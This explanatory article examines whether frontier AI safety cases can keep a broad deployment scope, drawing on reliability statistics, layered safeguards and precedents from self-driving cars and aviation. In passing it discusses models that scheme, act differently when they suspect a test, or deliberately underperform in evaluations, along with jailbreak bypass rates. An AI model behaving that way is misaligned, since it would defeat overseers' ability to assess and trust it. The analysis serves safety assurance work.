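# Whether safety cases for frontier AI can keep a broad scope as capabilities grow

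## What a safety case is and what its scope includes

A safety case sets out an organised argument, with evidence, for believing that a system is safe enough to use in a particular operational context, meaning where and how people will use it. Engineers in nuclear power, aviation and other hazardous industries have long written them. Since about 2024, researchers, governments and some AI companies have been trying to adapt the idea to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at any given time. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), one of the accounts that later work builds on, divides a safety case into four parts.

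A safety case's objectives define what "safe enough" means, for instance a ceiling on the yearly probability of a mass-casualty event. Its arguments break the objective into smaller claims that together imply it. Evidence, such as test results, expert judgement or records of company procedure, supports those claims. Scope is the range of conditions under which the argument holds. Buhl and colleagues sketch a case for an imaginary model that anyone with a free online account can use. Its scope includes a second AI system that flags suspected breaches of the usage policy to staff, and an allowance for a year of improvements in prompting and in the software around the model. Once improvements exceed that allowance, the developer has to write a new case.

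The reviewer assumes the system is unsafe until the developer convinces them otherwise. Test results or a checklist of good practices are therefore not a safety case on their own, because the developer must also explain why they are enough to show that the system is safe.

AI companies already publish safety frameworks, which overlap with safety cases. A safety framework is a company-wide policy for assessing and reducing severe risks from all its models. Most frameworks use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the policy requires stronger protections. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the ability to give significant help to people with basic technical training who want to make and deploy chemical or biological weapons. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), the evaluation group METR counted twelve companies with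 published frameworks, nine of which had capability thresholds. Following a framework does not complete a safety case. Buhl and colleagues point out that the developer must also justify the framework by showing that a model below the thresholds is safe enough to deploy as planned.

A system card accompanies the release of a particular model and describes its tests and safeguards. Anthropic's policy adds risk reports, which share much of their content with system cards but give an overall assessment of the risk from the company's current models. These reports are the closest thing in use to a full safety case. In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, from early 2025, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute doubted that anyone could yet write "full and correct" safety cases.

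### The dimensions of scope

Buhl and colleagues ask developers to specify the system and its setting, list the changes that would call for an updated case, and state any further restrictions. In practice, that means at least eight choices: the model version, who has access, what they may use it for, which tools it has and how freely it acts, whether the developer hosts it or publishes its weights, whether it serves outsiders or only the company's own staff, how long the case lasts, and which harms the case covers.

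A developer has to state which later changes to a system would leave its safety case valid. In a pilot report on sabotage risk, Anthropic (2025) built the argument around one closely studied model, Claude Opus 4, and then noted the conditions under which the same analysis would cover a later model. Companies that build on someone else's model have less control over such changes. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) notes that the supplier may update the model without notice, so the buyer cannot freeze the configuration that its safety case describes.

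The term "the model" is ambiguous because a network with web access, long-term memory and permission to run code is, for safety purposes, a different system from the same network in a plain chat window. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) lists tools, permissions and operating environments among the things that shift the frontier. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) shows one way to set the scope. In its example, an imaginary company called RobotCorp assures its own configured copy of a Gemini 2.5 agent, and its safety case relies on the base model without assuring it.

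Published safety cases can be vague about their scope. A six-person team reviewed Google DeepMind's argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model lacks the ability to cause severe harm through scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that the team could not tell whether the case covered the language model alone or also its tools, memory and guardrails. This may be partly because there is limited guidance on drawing boundaries around modular systems with parts from several vendors, as *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds.

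Who may use a system and what they may use it for are separate choices. A hospital could open a summarising tool to ten thousand staff, while a laboratory could give five researchers an unrestricted model. Buhl and colleagues add in a footnote that a developer who declares some use out of scope may also have to explain how it will prevent that use. This point deserves more prominence, because forbidding medical diagnosis in the terms of service doesn't make a general chatbot any less able to diagnose. If nobody enforces a narrow scope, the scope is broad in practice.

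How people access a model determines which protections the developer keeps. A developer that hosts the model can monitor requests, ban accounts and patch weaknesses. Once the developer publishes the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone can run and alter a copy, and the developer can't apply those measures to it.

Use inside the company also counts as deployment. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of automating machine-learning research. Some models may only ever be used internally. *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (Axios, 2026) reported that Anthropic was keeping in-house a model apparently more powerful than its best product. The scope of internal use can also be large. The reviewers of DeepMind's case could not establish whether "internal deployment" covered all of Google, which has roughly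 185,000 employees and is responsible for Android, Search and Gmail.

Buhl and colleagues mention two years as an example of a time limit for a safety case, while Anthropic promises a new risk report every three to six months. The DeepMind reviewers raised a harder problem than choosing a date. DeepMind's safety case depends partly on the model not having enough situational awareness, or grasp of its own circumstances, but situational awareness also makes a product more useful. The developer is therefore working to build some of the abilities that the case relies on the model lacking. The reviewers wanted the case to state what observed behaviour would make it invalid.

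Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, complain that AI safety cases also start too late. In established practice the document follows a system from early development to decommissioning, whereas the AI literature mostly addresses the decision to deploy. (Buhl and colleagues do recommend the longer view, though briefly.)

A safety case's scope also includes the harms it covers. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) covers only offensive cyber capabilities. DeepMind's top-level claim refers to severe harm in general, but the reviewers concluded that it was probably meant to cover only harm from misalignment. They could not tell whether it included ordinary mistakes, or a human criminal working with a scheming model. The case also didn't define "severe", so the reviewers defined it themselves as a single incident with losses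 above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties.

A case can be broad on one of these dimensions and narrow on another. Anthropic's February 2026 report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 concerns a widely available model, but it covers only harm that comes largely from the model's own actions. It excludes threats in which people intend the damage, including misuse by the public. People who ask whether safety cases can stay broad usually mean whether a developer can still let anyone use a model for more or less anything. A developer could nominally keep that breadth by shortening the list of harms the case covers.

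### One model, three safety cases

Suppose a developer has a model that can summarise documents well, find and exploit unknown flaws in software, and answer many questions about biology. The developer could try to argue that the model is safe in any one of three settings.

| | Record summaries at one hospital | 150 vetted security teams | Anyone with a free account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Named clinical staff | Staff of approved organisations | The public, hostile users included |
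| Uses | One task | Finding and fixing flaws in agreed systems | Open-ended |
| Tools | Read access to patient records | Code execution and network access to agreed targets | Whatever the product offers |
| Version | Fixed until the hospital retests | Changes by arrangement | Changes often |
| Main harms | Clinical error, leaked records | Unauthorised attacks, leaked flaws | Severe misuse of any kind, harmful actions by the model |

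For the hospital, the safety case must show that summaries don't drop an allergy or confuse two patients at an unacceptable rate, that records won't leak, and that the model won't follow instructions hidden in a referral letter. It must also show that staff will open the full record when they should, and that nobody can turn the summary window into a general chatbot. If that last claim holds, the model's ability to break into software hardly matters. The evidence is practical to gather, since clinicians can check a sample of summaries against the records.

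The product for the security teams is meant to have the dangerous ability, so the developer cannot argue that the model lacks it. Instead, the developer must rule out a vetted user attacking someone else's network, a stolen login, a leak of newly found flaws before they are fixed, and a model straying beyond the agreed targets. At twenty people per team, there are 3,000 users, which is too many to trust blindly, but the developer knows who they are, can log what they do and can cut them off. Anthropic (2026) describes this sort of arrangement in an October 2024 plan kept on its policy page. Partners whose work requires adjusted safeguards would first be vetted for their trustworthiness and the benefit of their project.

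The free account is the hard one. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, wrote out what the argument would need for a single pathway to harm through a publicly available assistant. The developer has to show:

- that the assistant poses no comparable risk by any other route;
- that the harmful requests in its tests resemble those real attackers would send;
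- that the testers who try to get around the safeguards are more competent, on average, than the attackers they stand in for;
- that the model behaves in tests as it does in use;
- that staff can correct a growing weakness in time, for which the example allows one month;
- that the safeguards stay in place and keep working for as long as the assistant is available.

The attackers in this example are novices, people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. The developer would have to deal separately with experts, organised groups and every other pathway.

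A safety case for offering a model to the public through free accounts has a wide scope, but it does not cover a hospital's use of the same model. Safety frameworks concentrate on catastrophic harm. A good argument that the public cannot use a model to make a weapon is not evidence that a hospital can trust the model's summaries, so the hospital still has to make its own case for relying on them.

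### Kinds of argument

Which of these cases a developer can make depends partly on the type of argument available to it. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues distinguish four types. The inability argument is that the system cannot cause the harm even if it or its user tries. The safeguard argument, which they call a control argument, is that measures around or inside a capable system, such as monitoring, prevent the harm. The trustworthiness argument is that the system could do harm but reliably behaves as intended. The deference argument is that AI advisers at least as credible as human decision-makers judge the system safe. Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move through the four in that order as systems become more powerful.

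A broad scope becomes harder to defend as models improve, because the first argument a developer loses is inability, the one that best supports open access. An inability argument, as Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues define it, has to hold in any realistic setting, even if the developer has released the weights. If it succeeds, it hardly matters who has access. A safeguard argument holds only where the safeguards operate, and only against attackers no better than the testers. A trustworthiness argument has to cover situations that testers never tried and inputs so rare that tests miss them, and a larger, more varied public will produce more of both.

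Buhl and colleagues similarly forecast in 2024 that early safety cases would argue that a system lacks dangerous capabilities, and that later systems would cross the dangerous thresholds and need other arguments. Methods for making those other arguments were immature at the time. The shift has begun, at least in policy, with Anthropic's current framework committing the company to maintaining classifiers that automatically filter requests and answers to guard against chemical and biological misuse.

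### The open question about breadth

The UK Ministry of Defence defines a safety case in terms of safety "for a given application in a given environment", a definition that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) quotes. A general-purpose assistant has no given application, so Buhl and colleagues interpret "operational context" loosely enough to include widespread release to many users with open-ended uses. They acknowledge that nobody can realistically assess every risk scenario for such a system one at a time, and that greater capability may make assurance even harder.

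The paper describes two possible outcomes. Developers may have to narrow the scope and argue safety for specific applications instead of general release, or risk assessment and mitigation may improve enough to keep the scope broad. The paper does not predict which will happen, but it favors a broad scope insofar as assurance is possible, because developers gain commercially and more people can put the systems to beneficial use, which benefits society.

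That "insofar" matters because a shared interest in wide release is a reason to work on better methods, but it doesn't affect whether those methods will succeed. A developer that cannot defend the free-account case might still defend the one for 150 security teams, which is well short of general release but far wider than a single application. Buhl and colleagues also hold that developers should not deploy sufficiently advanced systems until there is reasonable confidence that the risk is acceptable. This leaves open the possibility that, for a time, no scope will meet that test for some systems.

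## What a broad safety claim requires in theory

In the sample safety case by Buhl and colleagues, the developer has to show that the system is safe enough, meaning that it has less than a one in ten million (10⁻⁷) chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more. The figure is only an illustration, and a regulator might well choose a looser one. But even a target a thousand times looser would face most of the difficulties below, because a developer can't demonstrate risks nearly that low by testing alone.

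### What a clean test record shows

Suppose a system fails on a fraction p of trials, and the trials are independent and representative of real use. The chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when n is about 3/p. A tester who sees no failures in n trials can therefore put a 95% upper confidence bound of about 3/n on the failure rate. Three hundred trials without a failure support a claim that the rate is at most about 1%, and 3,000 support a claim of 0.1%. If one trial is a year of the whole deployment, supporting a claim that the system meets the 10⁻⁷ objective would take about thirty million years without a failure.

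Engineers of safety-critical software argued about this in the early 1990s, when civil aviation required fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculated how confident a failure-free record should make an observer with no prior opinion of the software. After t hours without a failure, the chance of running another s hours without one is t/(t + s). A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failure therefore has even odds of lasting 1,000 more, and an observer who wants even odds of 10⁹ failure-free hours must first observe 10⁹ failure-free hours, or about 114,000 years.

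In the same year Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, estimated how long it would take to test a system with a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing in a ten-hour mission. A single copy would run for over a million years, on average, before failing. With ten thousand copies, the first failure would take 114 years. They found an exception for systems that receive few inputs and that testers can run quickly. At a tenth of a second per test, a system that takes ten inputs a second needs the full million years, one that takes an input a day needs 1.3 years, and one that takes an input a month needs 16 days. The exception did little for flight controls, but it matters a good deal for the scope of an AI safety case, since a narrow deployment may receive few enough inputs to test directly.

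Finding and fixing failures brings diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini give data from a command-and-control system whose estimated mean time to the next failure rose from 289 to 1,054 time units between the 40th failure and the 130th. Total testing time rose from 6,380 units to 74,364, so by the end each unit of mean time to failure had taken about three times as much testing. Testing finds the common faults early and leaves the rare ones. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Developers who patch jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards) face a similar problem, except that attackers search for the rare faults.

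Computing has become much cheaper since then. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that simulation now makes very long test runs feasible, but point out that the doubt is then about the test equipment and the "oracle", the means of deciding whether an output was a failure. For a language model, the oracle is often another model. The bound hardly changes if the oracle overlooks a random 1% of harmful answers, but if it can't recognise some kind of harmful answer at all, that kind goes untested however many trials the developer runs.

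The requirement that trials represent real use is even harder to meet. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to test software in one environment and predict its reliability in another. The developer of a public assistant doesn't know before release what people will ask. Attackers will pick inputs that ordinary traffic doesn't contain, and a model may behave differently when it detects a test.

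### Adding what the developer already knows

Developers never start from complete ignorance, and a Bayesian analysis lets them combine test results with other evidence, such as how they built the system. But the conclusion may then rest entirely on an optimistic starting belief. To guard against this, conservative Bayesian inference has the assessor state only the beliefs they can defend, then finds the least favourable full set of beliefs consistent with them.

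*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies the method to self-driving cars. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per hundred million miles in 2013. Under the 3/n rule, showing with 95% confidence that a car is at least as safe requires 275 million miles without a death. An assessor who starts out 90% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than humans needs only 69 million miles, while one who starts out 10% confident of this needs 476 million.

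So good prior evidence cuts the required testing to a quarter, which helps, but testing falls short of a catastrophic-risk target by many orders of magnitude. Also, if the assessor's only prior belief is that the car probably meets some engineering goal, no amount of failure-free driving will support a claim stricter than that goal.

A new version of a system can need more testing than the old one did, even if the assessor thinks it is probably no worse. Suppose the old version has driven its 69 million clean miles and the assessor is 99% confident that the new version is no worse. The new version then needs about 19 million miles of its own. At 80% confidence it needs about 170 million, more than the old version needed starting from zero, because the assessor had strong direct evidence about the old version and has only a comparison for the new one. An AI developer's new model is usually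 more capable than the last, so the claim that it is no worse is the one in doubt.

Test results may also be correlated. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) notes earlier findings that small departures from independence can significantly change the assessment. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) reports that, under some starting beliefs, additional clean runs eventually reduce a cautious assessor's confidence, since a very long clean record may mean only that the tests resemble one another. However, *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) describes a case in which the cautious assessment stays close to the ordinary one.

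A developer could also release the system to a few people and widen access as the record of safe operation grows. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a formal version for vehicles, called confidence bootstrapping, which ties each stage of deployment to a conservative bound on failure-free operation over the next period. Staged release suits harms that are common enough to learn from and mild enough to survive. It helps much less with mass-casualty events, because a year without incidents among 10,000 users is almost no evidence about a 10⁻⁷ risk, and the most dangerous attackers may not be among those users.

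### How risk grows with queries and attackers

Assessing a system's overall risk requires multiplying its failure rate per use by the amount of use. Littlewood and Strigini note that a flight system that exactly meets the 10⁻⁹ requirement still has about a 10% chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

The same multiplication applies to a chatbot. Two illustrative deployments might handle 100,000 and one billion queries a day, with the only requirement being that each keep its expected number of seriously harmful answers below one a year.

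| | 10⁵ queries a day | 10⁹ queries a day |
|---|---|---|
| Queries per year | 3.65 × 10⁷ | 3.65 × 10¹¹ |
| Highest tolerable failure rate per query | 2.7 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.7 × 10⁻¹² |
| Clean trials for 95% confidence | about 10⁸ | about 10¹² |
| Cost at one cent per trial | about $1 million | about $11 billion |

The developer has to test roughly three years' worth of traffic before release, whatever the volume. A developer could conceivably do that for the smaller deployment if it had a trustworthy oracle.

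Buhl and colleagues suggest a far stricter goal than one harmful answer a year. If one harmful answer in a thousand led to a mass-casualty event, the larger deployment would need a failure rate of about 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁶ per query to meet their 10⁻⁷ objective. Demonstrating that rate would take about 10¹⁶ trials without a harmful answer.

Averages over all queries also obscure the risk from people trying to cause harm. If each attacker independently has a chance q of finding a bypass, the chance that at least one of N attackers succeeds is 1 − (1 − q)ᴺ. If q is 0.1%, that chance is about 10% for 100 attackers and almost 100% for 10,000. The 150 security teams in the earlier example have 3,000 users in total. If one in a thousand is hostile, there are three attackers and a 0.3% chance of a bypass. A free service with ten million users and the same proportion of hostile ones has 10,000 attackers.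 Vetting users reduces the risk by lowering N, even if the safeguards are no better.

Showing that q, the chance that a single attacker finds a bypass, is at most 0.1% takes 3,000 testers by the 3/n rule. Each must be as skilled and persistent as a real attacker, and all must fail. Keeping the chance of any bypass below 1% against 10,000 attackers requires a q of about one in a million, which would take three million such testers to show.

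Real attackers aren't independent. If they all try the same published tricks, 10,000 of them may amount to a few hundred independent attempts, which makes a first success less likely. But once somebody succeeds and posts the method, everyone can use it. An attacker who bypasses the safeguards still has to turn the model's help into a working weapon or intrusion before causing a catastrophe. A safety case can count those steps as further protection, but it needs evidence on how hard they are for somebody with the model's help.

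### What a second layer of safeguards adds

Developers can combine safeguards so that no single one has to stop every attack. Suppose a model refuses harmful requests and a separate filter checks its answers, and each misses 1% of attacks. If the misses are independent, both miss the same attack 0.01% of the time, so adding the filter cuts the rate of missed attacks a hundredfold.

If two layers each miss 1% of attacks, a tenth of each layer's misses might come from a shared cause, perhaps a disguise that neither layer's training data contained. Those attacks, 0.1% of the total, get through both layers. The remaining 0.9% on each side coincide by chance about 0.008% of the time. The joint miss rate is about 0.11%, eleven times what it would be if all the misses were independent. Engineers call this common-cause failure. A third layer with the same blind spot would only lower the rate to about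 0.1%, and more layers of the same kind would not bring it below that.

There is good evidence that failures in separately written versions of a program are not independent. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independence would allow. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too, even if the two teams never spoke. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, in *Modelling software design diversity*, still see clear evidence that using diverse versions makes a system somewhat more reliable than a single version.

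Butler and Finelli add that for very reliable systems nobody can check by experiment whether failures are independent. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours, and their failures are independent, they would fail together at a rate of about 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. Even if the true rate were a thousand times higher, a century of testing would probably show no joint failures.

Independence is easier to test in AI safeguards because they fail more often. If testers send 10,000 attacks through both layers at once, they should expect one joint miss if the layers fail independently and eleven in the shared-cause example, a difference they could detect. Multiplying miss rates measured separately for each layer isn't good enough. Developers should also prefer layers that work in different ways. Identity checks and an answer filter probably share fewer blind spots than two filters with the same training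 data.

### Arguments that cover every case at once

All the arithmetic so far assumes that each query carries some small risk. Some arguments avoid counting queries altogether.

An inability argument is the clearest example of a broad safety argument, because it holds however many people ask the model for help. Goemans and colleagues use this form in their cyber template. One of its main claims is that the system would give attackers no uplift with conventional attacks in any realistic setting, even without safeguards. To check such a claim, testers pick a step that the harm requires, give the model every advantage, and see whether it can complete the step. A few hundred hard tests might be enough, rather than a sample of a trillion ordinary queries. The case then depends on whether the harm really requires that step and whether the testers elicited the model's full capabilities. Buhl and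 colleagues' sketch allows for improvements to the model, including further training with over 10% of the computation used in pre-training.

Removing an access route has a similar effect. A model with no network connection can't attack a server directly, whatever anyone types. It can still tell a person how to do it, so some of the hazard remains. Removing the connection also makes the model less useful, and it narrows the safety case's scope to a model with fewer tools, even if anyone can still use it.

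Strigini and Povyakalo (2013) give a formal parallel in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*. They consider the probability that a program has no safety-relevant faults. If that probability is 90%, the program has at least a 90% chance of never failing, however long it runs and however it is used within its requirements. To support a 90% chance of no failures over just 10,000 demands using a failure rate instead, one would have to show a rate of about 10⁻⁵ per demand.

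Their result also shows how much assurance a clean record gives as a fleet grows. Suppose there is initially a 50% chance that a system in a fleet of cars is free of faults. After one clean year, the chance of a second is over 80% in the worst case, provided the fleet stays the same size. If the fleet grows a hundredfold, their formula gives about 52%, close to the initial 50% belief that the system has no faults. A record from a small deployment therefore gives little assurance about a much larger one, and most of the assurance has to come from the original reasons for thinking the system had no faults.

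While the inability argument holds, the risk per harmful request is effectively zero, and so is the total risk across a billion requests. Once the argument fails, each harmful request carries a small risk, and the developer has to know how large that risk is, how many attackers there are, which safeguards could fail for the same reason, and how all of this changes over time. A model only slightly more capable than its predecessor may therefore need a safety case based on a different kind of evidence.

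### How much confidence an argument can carry

A safety case can also be wrong. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) ask what a decision-maker should assume when an expert claims that a system's failure probability is below y but assigns probability x to the claim being false. In the worst case, the system always fails if the claim is false, so the overall probability of failure is at most x + y − xy.

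For the 10⁻⁷ objective, this means that an expert who is 99% confident that the yearly risk is below 10⁻⁷ has justified a worst-case figure of about 1%. Almost all of that figure comes from the expert's 1% of doubt. The worst case is harsh because it assumes that a model with a flawed safety case is certain to cause a catastrophe within the year. But even if the chance is only one in a thousand, the 1% of doubt contributes 10⁻⁵, which is 100 times the objective.

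The doubts also add up as the argument gets longer. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) applied Assurance 2.0, an established method for building safety cases and assessing confidence in them, to a fragment of the cyber template. The fragment's conclusion is that within seven days of a new kind of AI-enabled attack, the developer will have detected it and taken the system offline. Three claims support this: monitoring detects the attack within one day, staff revise the safety case within five more, and the system goes offline within another day. Four side-claims justify the steps from the evidence to these claims.

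Reaching 95% confidence in the conclusion requires about 99.3% confidence in each of the seven parts, because 0.993 to the seventh power is about 0.95. More modest illustrative figures, including 60% for detection, gave about 20% confidence in the conclusion. These seven parts are a small piece of a case about one type of harm. A case with fifty such parts at 99.3% each would give around 70%.

Barrett and colleagues caution that the calculation treats the parts as independent and all of them as necessary, so a thorough argument scores lower than a sloppy one with fewer steps. Separate lines of argument for the same claim could raise confidence, if they don't share assumptions. They leave open whether anyone can reach the confidence that catastrophic harms call for. They also describe a difficulty that more effort may not fix. Nobody can test a model for attacks that nobody has imagined, so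 the template relies on monitoring after release. But assessing doubts about the monitoring means estimating the harm from those same attacks. They suggest putting more weight on resilience, meaning society's or the system's ability to absorb such an attack.

Another option is to require less reliability from the part that is hardest to assess. The software that shuts down Britain's Sizewell B nuclear reactor was originally required to fail on no more than one demand in 10,000. Bishop and colleagues say that industry experts couldn't agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant found that one in 1,000 was enough, partly because a simpler hardware system backed up the software and could support a stronger claim. Later testing supported the weaker figure (4,602 demands without a failure are enough for 99% confidence in it). An AI developer might similarly rely on protections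 outside the model, such as screening by companies that sell synthetic DNA, but it would then depend on organisations it doesn't control.

### Five conditions for a broad claim

Five conditions follow from all this. The list is this reference's own synthesis, not an established standard.

Hazard coverage comes first because an argument gives no assurance about a route to harm that nobody listed. The developer should be able to show that the search for hazards was systematic, that it included a search by outsiders whose job was to find omissions, and that the latest rounds found nothing important. Barrett and colleagues mention an outside review which discovered that a missile-defence system was at risk of launching inadvertently. A member of the review team attributed the discovery partly to the reviewers having no strong bias towards confirming that the system was safe. Since no search is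 complete, the developer also needs some protection that doesn't depend on having foreseen the hazard. Hazard coverage is much harder to achieve for open-ended use than for a single task.

For each hazard on the list, the developer needs a capability bound, an upper limit on what the model could contribute to the harm. Skilled testers should be unable to get the model to complete a step that the harm requires, even with the safeguards off, good tools and the freedom to retrain it. The model should fall short by a margin that covers the improvements expected while the safety case is in force. If the model can complete that step, the developer still needs a bound, though a less reassuring one, because the damage from a harmful request that the safeguards miss depends on how much the model can do.

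Where the bound doesn't rule out the harm, the developer needs safeguards that hold at scale. Testers have to attack all the layers together, with the skill and persistence of real attackers. The developer then scales the measured miss rate to the number of attackers and attempts the scope allows, accounts for failures with a common cause and bypasses that attackers share, and compares the result with the objective. A miss rate of 0.1% might be acceptable for 3,000 vetted users but far too high for a model open to the public.

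These measurements are of little use unless the model behaves in deployment as it does in tests. Buhl and colleagues' inability argument depends on this as much as any safeguard does, because a model that deliberately underperforms in tests would make the capability bound wrong. To meet this condition, a developer could publish predictions from its tests and compare them with what it observes in deployment, and show separately that the model doesn't act differently when it suspects a test. Comparing predictions with observations will provide only weak evidence about rare and severe behaviour, so the developer would also need some evidence about why the model behaves as it does.

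The last condition is that the developer keeps the case up to date. New versions, new tools and newly published bypasses can make a premise false, and the developer has to notice, revise the case, and restrict or withdraw the system before serious harm follows. One possible standard is the seven-day limit in the cyber template, which a developer could test itself against with unannounced drills. Speed matters more with a broad scope, because more people can exploit a weakness in the meantime. If the weights are public, the capability bound has to hold for as long as copies survive.

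## What other industries show about widening scope

Makers of self-driving cars and twin-engine airliners wanted permission to operate far more widely than they could justify at first. Both got it in steps, using their operating record from each step to support the next.

### Self-driving cars

The safety case for a self-driving car applies within an operational design domain, the set of conditions the car is designed to drive in, such as particular roads, weather and speeds. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has long based its decisions on these domains. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) bases readiness on the risks specific to a domain.

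*Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) describes an even narrower scope. Waymo's safety case covers its ride-hailing service with no human driver, not the driving software in general, so it excluded the company's goods-delivery business, which used the same software. The safety of a fleet also depends on dispatching, roadside assistance and the remote staff who advise the cars, so assessors must examine the whole service. The scope also specifies the vehicle and the size of the deployment.

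Before each release, Waymo's staff review it against twelve criteria, which Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025) set out in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*. One compares the predicted collision rate with that of human drivers. Another covers the most severe crashes and includes a practical measure of hazard coverage, which is how often staff still discover new kinds of dangerous scenario. A safety board then decides whether to approve the release, and how widely. It can exclude denser fog from the approved driving conditions, send the software to part of the fleet first, cap the fleet's total mileage, or allow fewer miles in a city with less predictable weather. Capping mileage, like vetting users, lowers the total risk even if the risk per mile stays the same. The paper omits the numerical targets, some of which Waymo has published elsewhere, so readers can't tell from it how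 strict the criteria are.

Waymo widened its San Diego service in stages. In July 2026 it was preparing to remove the human supervisors from its cars there (Holt, 2026, *Waymo will soon go fully autonomous in four more cities*). By September it was gradually admitting people who had signed up (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). On 14 October, Waymo announced in *From the road* (2026) that anyone in the city could hail a ride. Two weeks later, San Diego was one of five areas that together gained nearly 250 square miles of coverage within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). Weather has been a separate limit. In *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025), Waymo said that its cars could handle rain, fog, sandstorms and freezing temperatures, but that it was still working on snow.

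Waymo has also had to narrow its scope. In November 2026 it paused all freeway driving in the United States while its cars were having trouble with construction zones and emergency vehicles (Anderson, 2026, *Waymo Has Just Stopped All Freeway Operations In The U.S.*). The pause partly supports the method, because the company noticed a problem and withdrew from the affected roads without closing the whole service. It also suggests that the review before the freeway launch had missed or underrated some hazards.

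By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo estimates that they had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. That is a difference of 55 crashes, which implies about three for Waymo and 58 for human drivers. Waymo also had 82% fewer crashes causing any injury by the same comparison. Waymo did this analysis itself, but it used crash reports that federal regulators require, and it publishes the data so that others can check the result.

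The record supports narrower conclusions than the mileage might suggest. At the 2013 death rate that Zhao and colleagues used, human drivers would cause only about three deaths over that distance, too few for a useful comparison based on deaths alone. Analysts also cautioned that the cars in an earlier version of the dataset drove only on pre-mapped urban roads (Quartz, 2026). Waymo's human benchmarks exclude freeways, so the published comparison could not have shown whether its cars were safer than human drivers on freeways, where the company later had to pull back.

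### Twin-engine airliners

For decades, American rules required twin-engine airliners to stay close enough to a suitable airport to reach it within 60 minutes on one engine, which forced detours on ocean routes. In 1985 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began allowing approved airlines 120 minutes, and in 1988 it extended this to 180. Later rules allow even longer diversions. The FAA ties each step to how often the aircraft's type of engine shuts down in flight worldwide.

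| Permitted diversion | Maximum shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours | Chance of losing the other engine during the diversion |
|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes | 0.05 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 180 minutes | 0.02 | about 1 in 17,000 |
| 330 minutes | 0.01 | about 1 in 18,000 |

The last column multiplies the shutdown rate by the length of the diversion, assuming that the engines fail independently. If the FAA had kept the 0.05 limit for 330-minute diversions, the chance of the second engine shutting down during the diversion would be about 1 in 3,600. The stricter limits more than make up for the longer time on one engine. The engines might not fail independently if a mechanic made the same mistake on both, so the rules restrict airlines from having one person do the same work on both during a single maintenance visit.

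The scheme works because single-engine shutdowns are usually survivable and common enough for regulators to measure their rate. Losing both engines over an ocean is far too rare to measure directly. The FAA's standard route to approval calls for 250,000 engine-hours of service, in which an engine that only just met the 120-minute limit would shut down about a dozen times.

The Boeing 777 had no airline record when it entered service in 1995, but American regulators had already approved it to fly up to 180 minutes from the nearest suitable airport. Boeing relied on extensive testing and on what it had learned from failures in earlier aircraft. This is probably the closest precedent for releasing a new AI model to everyone on its first day, but Boeing's engineers already knew a great deal about how jet engines fail.

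### Whether the same steps would work for frontier AI

Both industries began with limits they could enforce. Waymo can decline a trip outside its service area, and an airline can plan a route that stays within its permitted diversion time. An AI developer can also limit how many people have access or withhold a tool such as code execution, and some developers release models in stages. Limiting what people use the model for is harder. A car's software can detect whether the car is on a freeway, but a chatbot often can't distinguish a student's question about a pathogen from one asked by somebody planning an attack.

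Widening scope in steps also requires the safety record at one step to predict the record at the next. For ordinary mistakes, this should work about as well for AI as it does for cars. The rate at which a model gives bad medical advice to 100,000 users will probably be close to the rate for a million similar users. This is less likely to hold for attacks, because attackers look for failures and share what they find. Under Waymo's criteria, reviewers compare collisions per million miles with a human benchmark, but for cyberattacks they judge how hard an attack would be and how much damage it could do.

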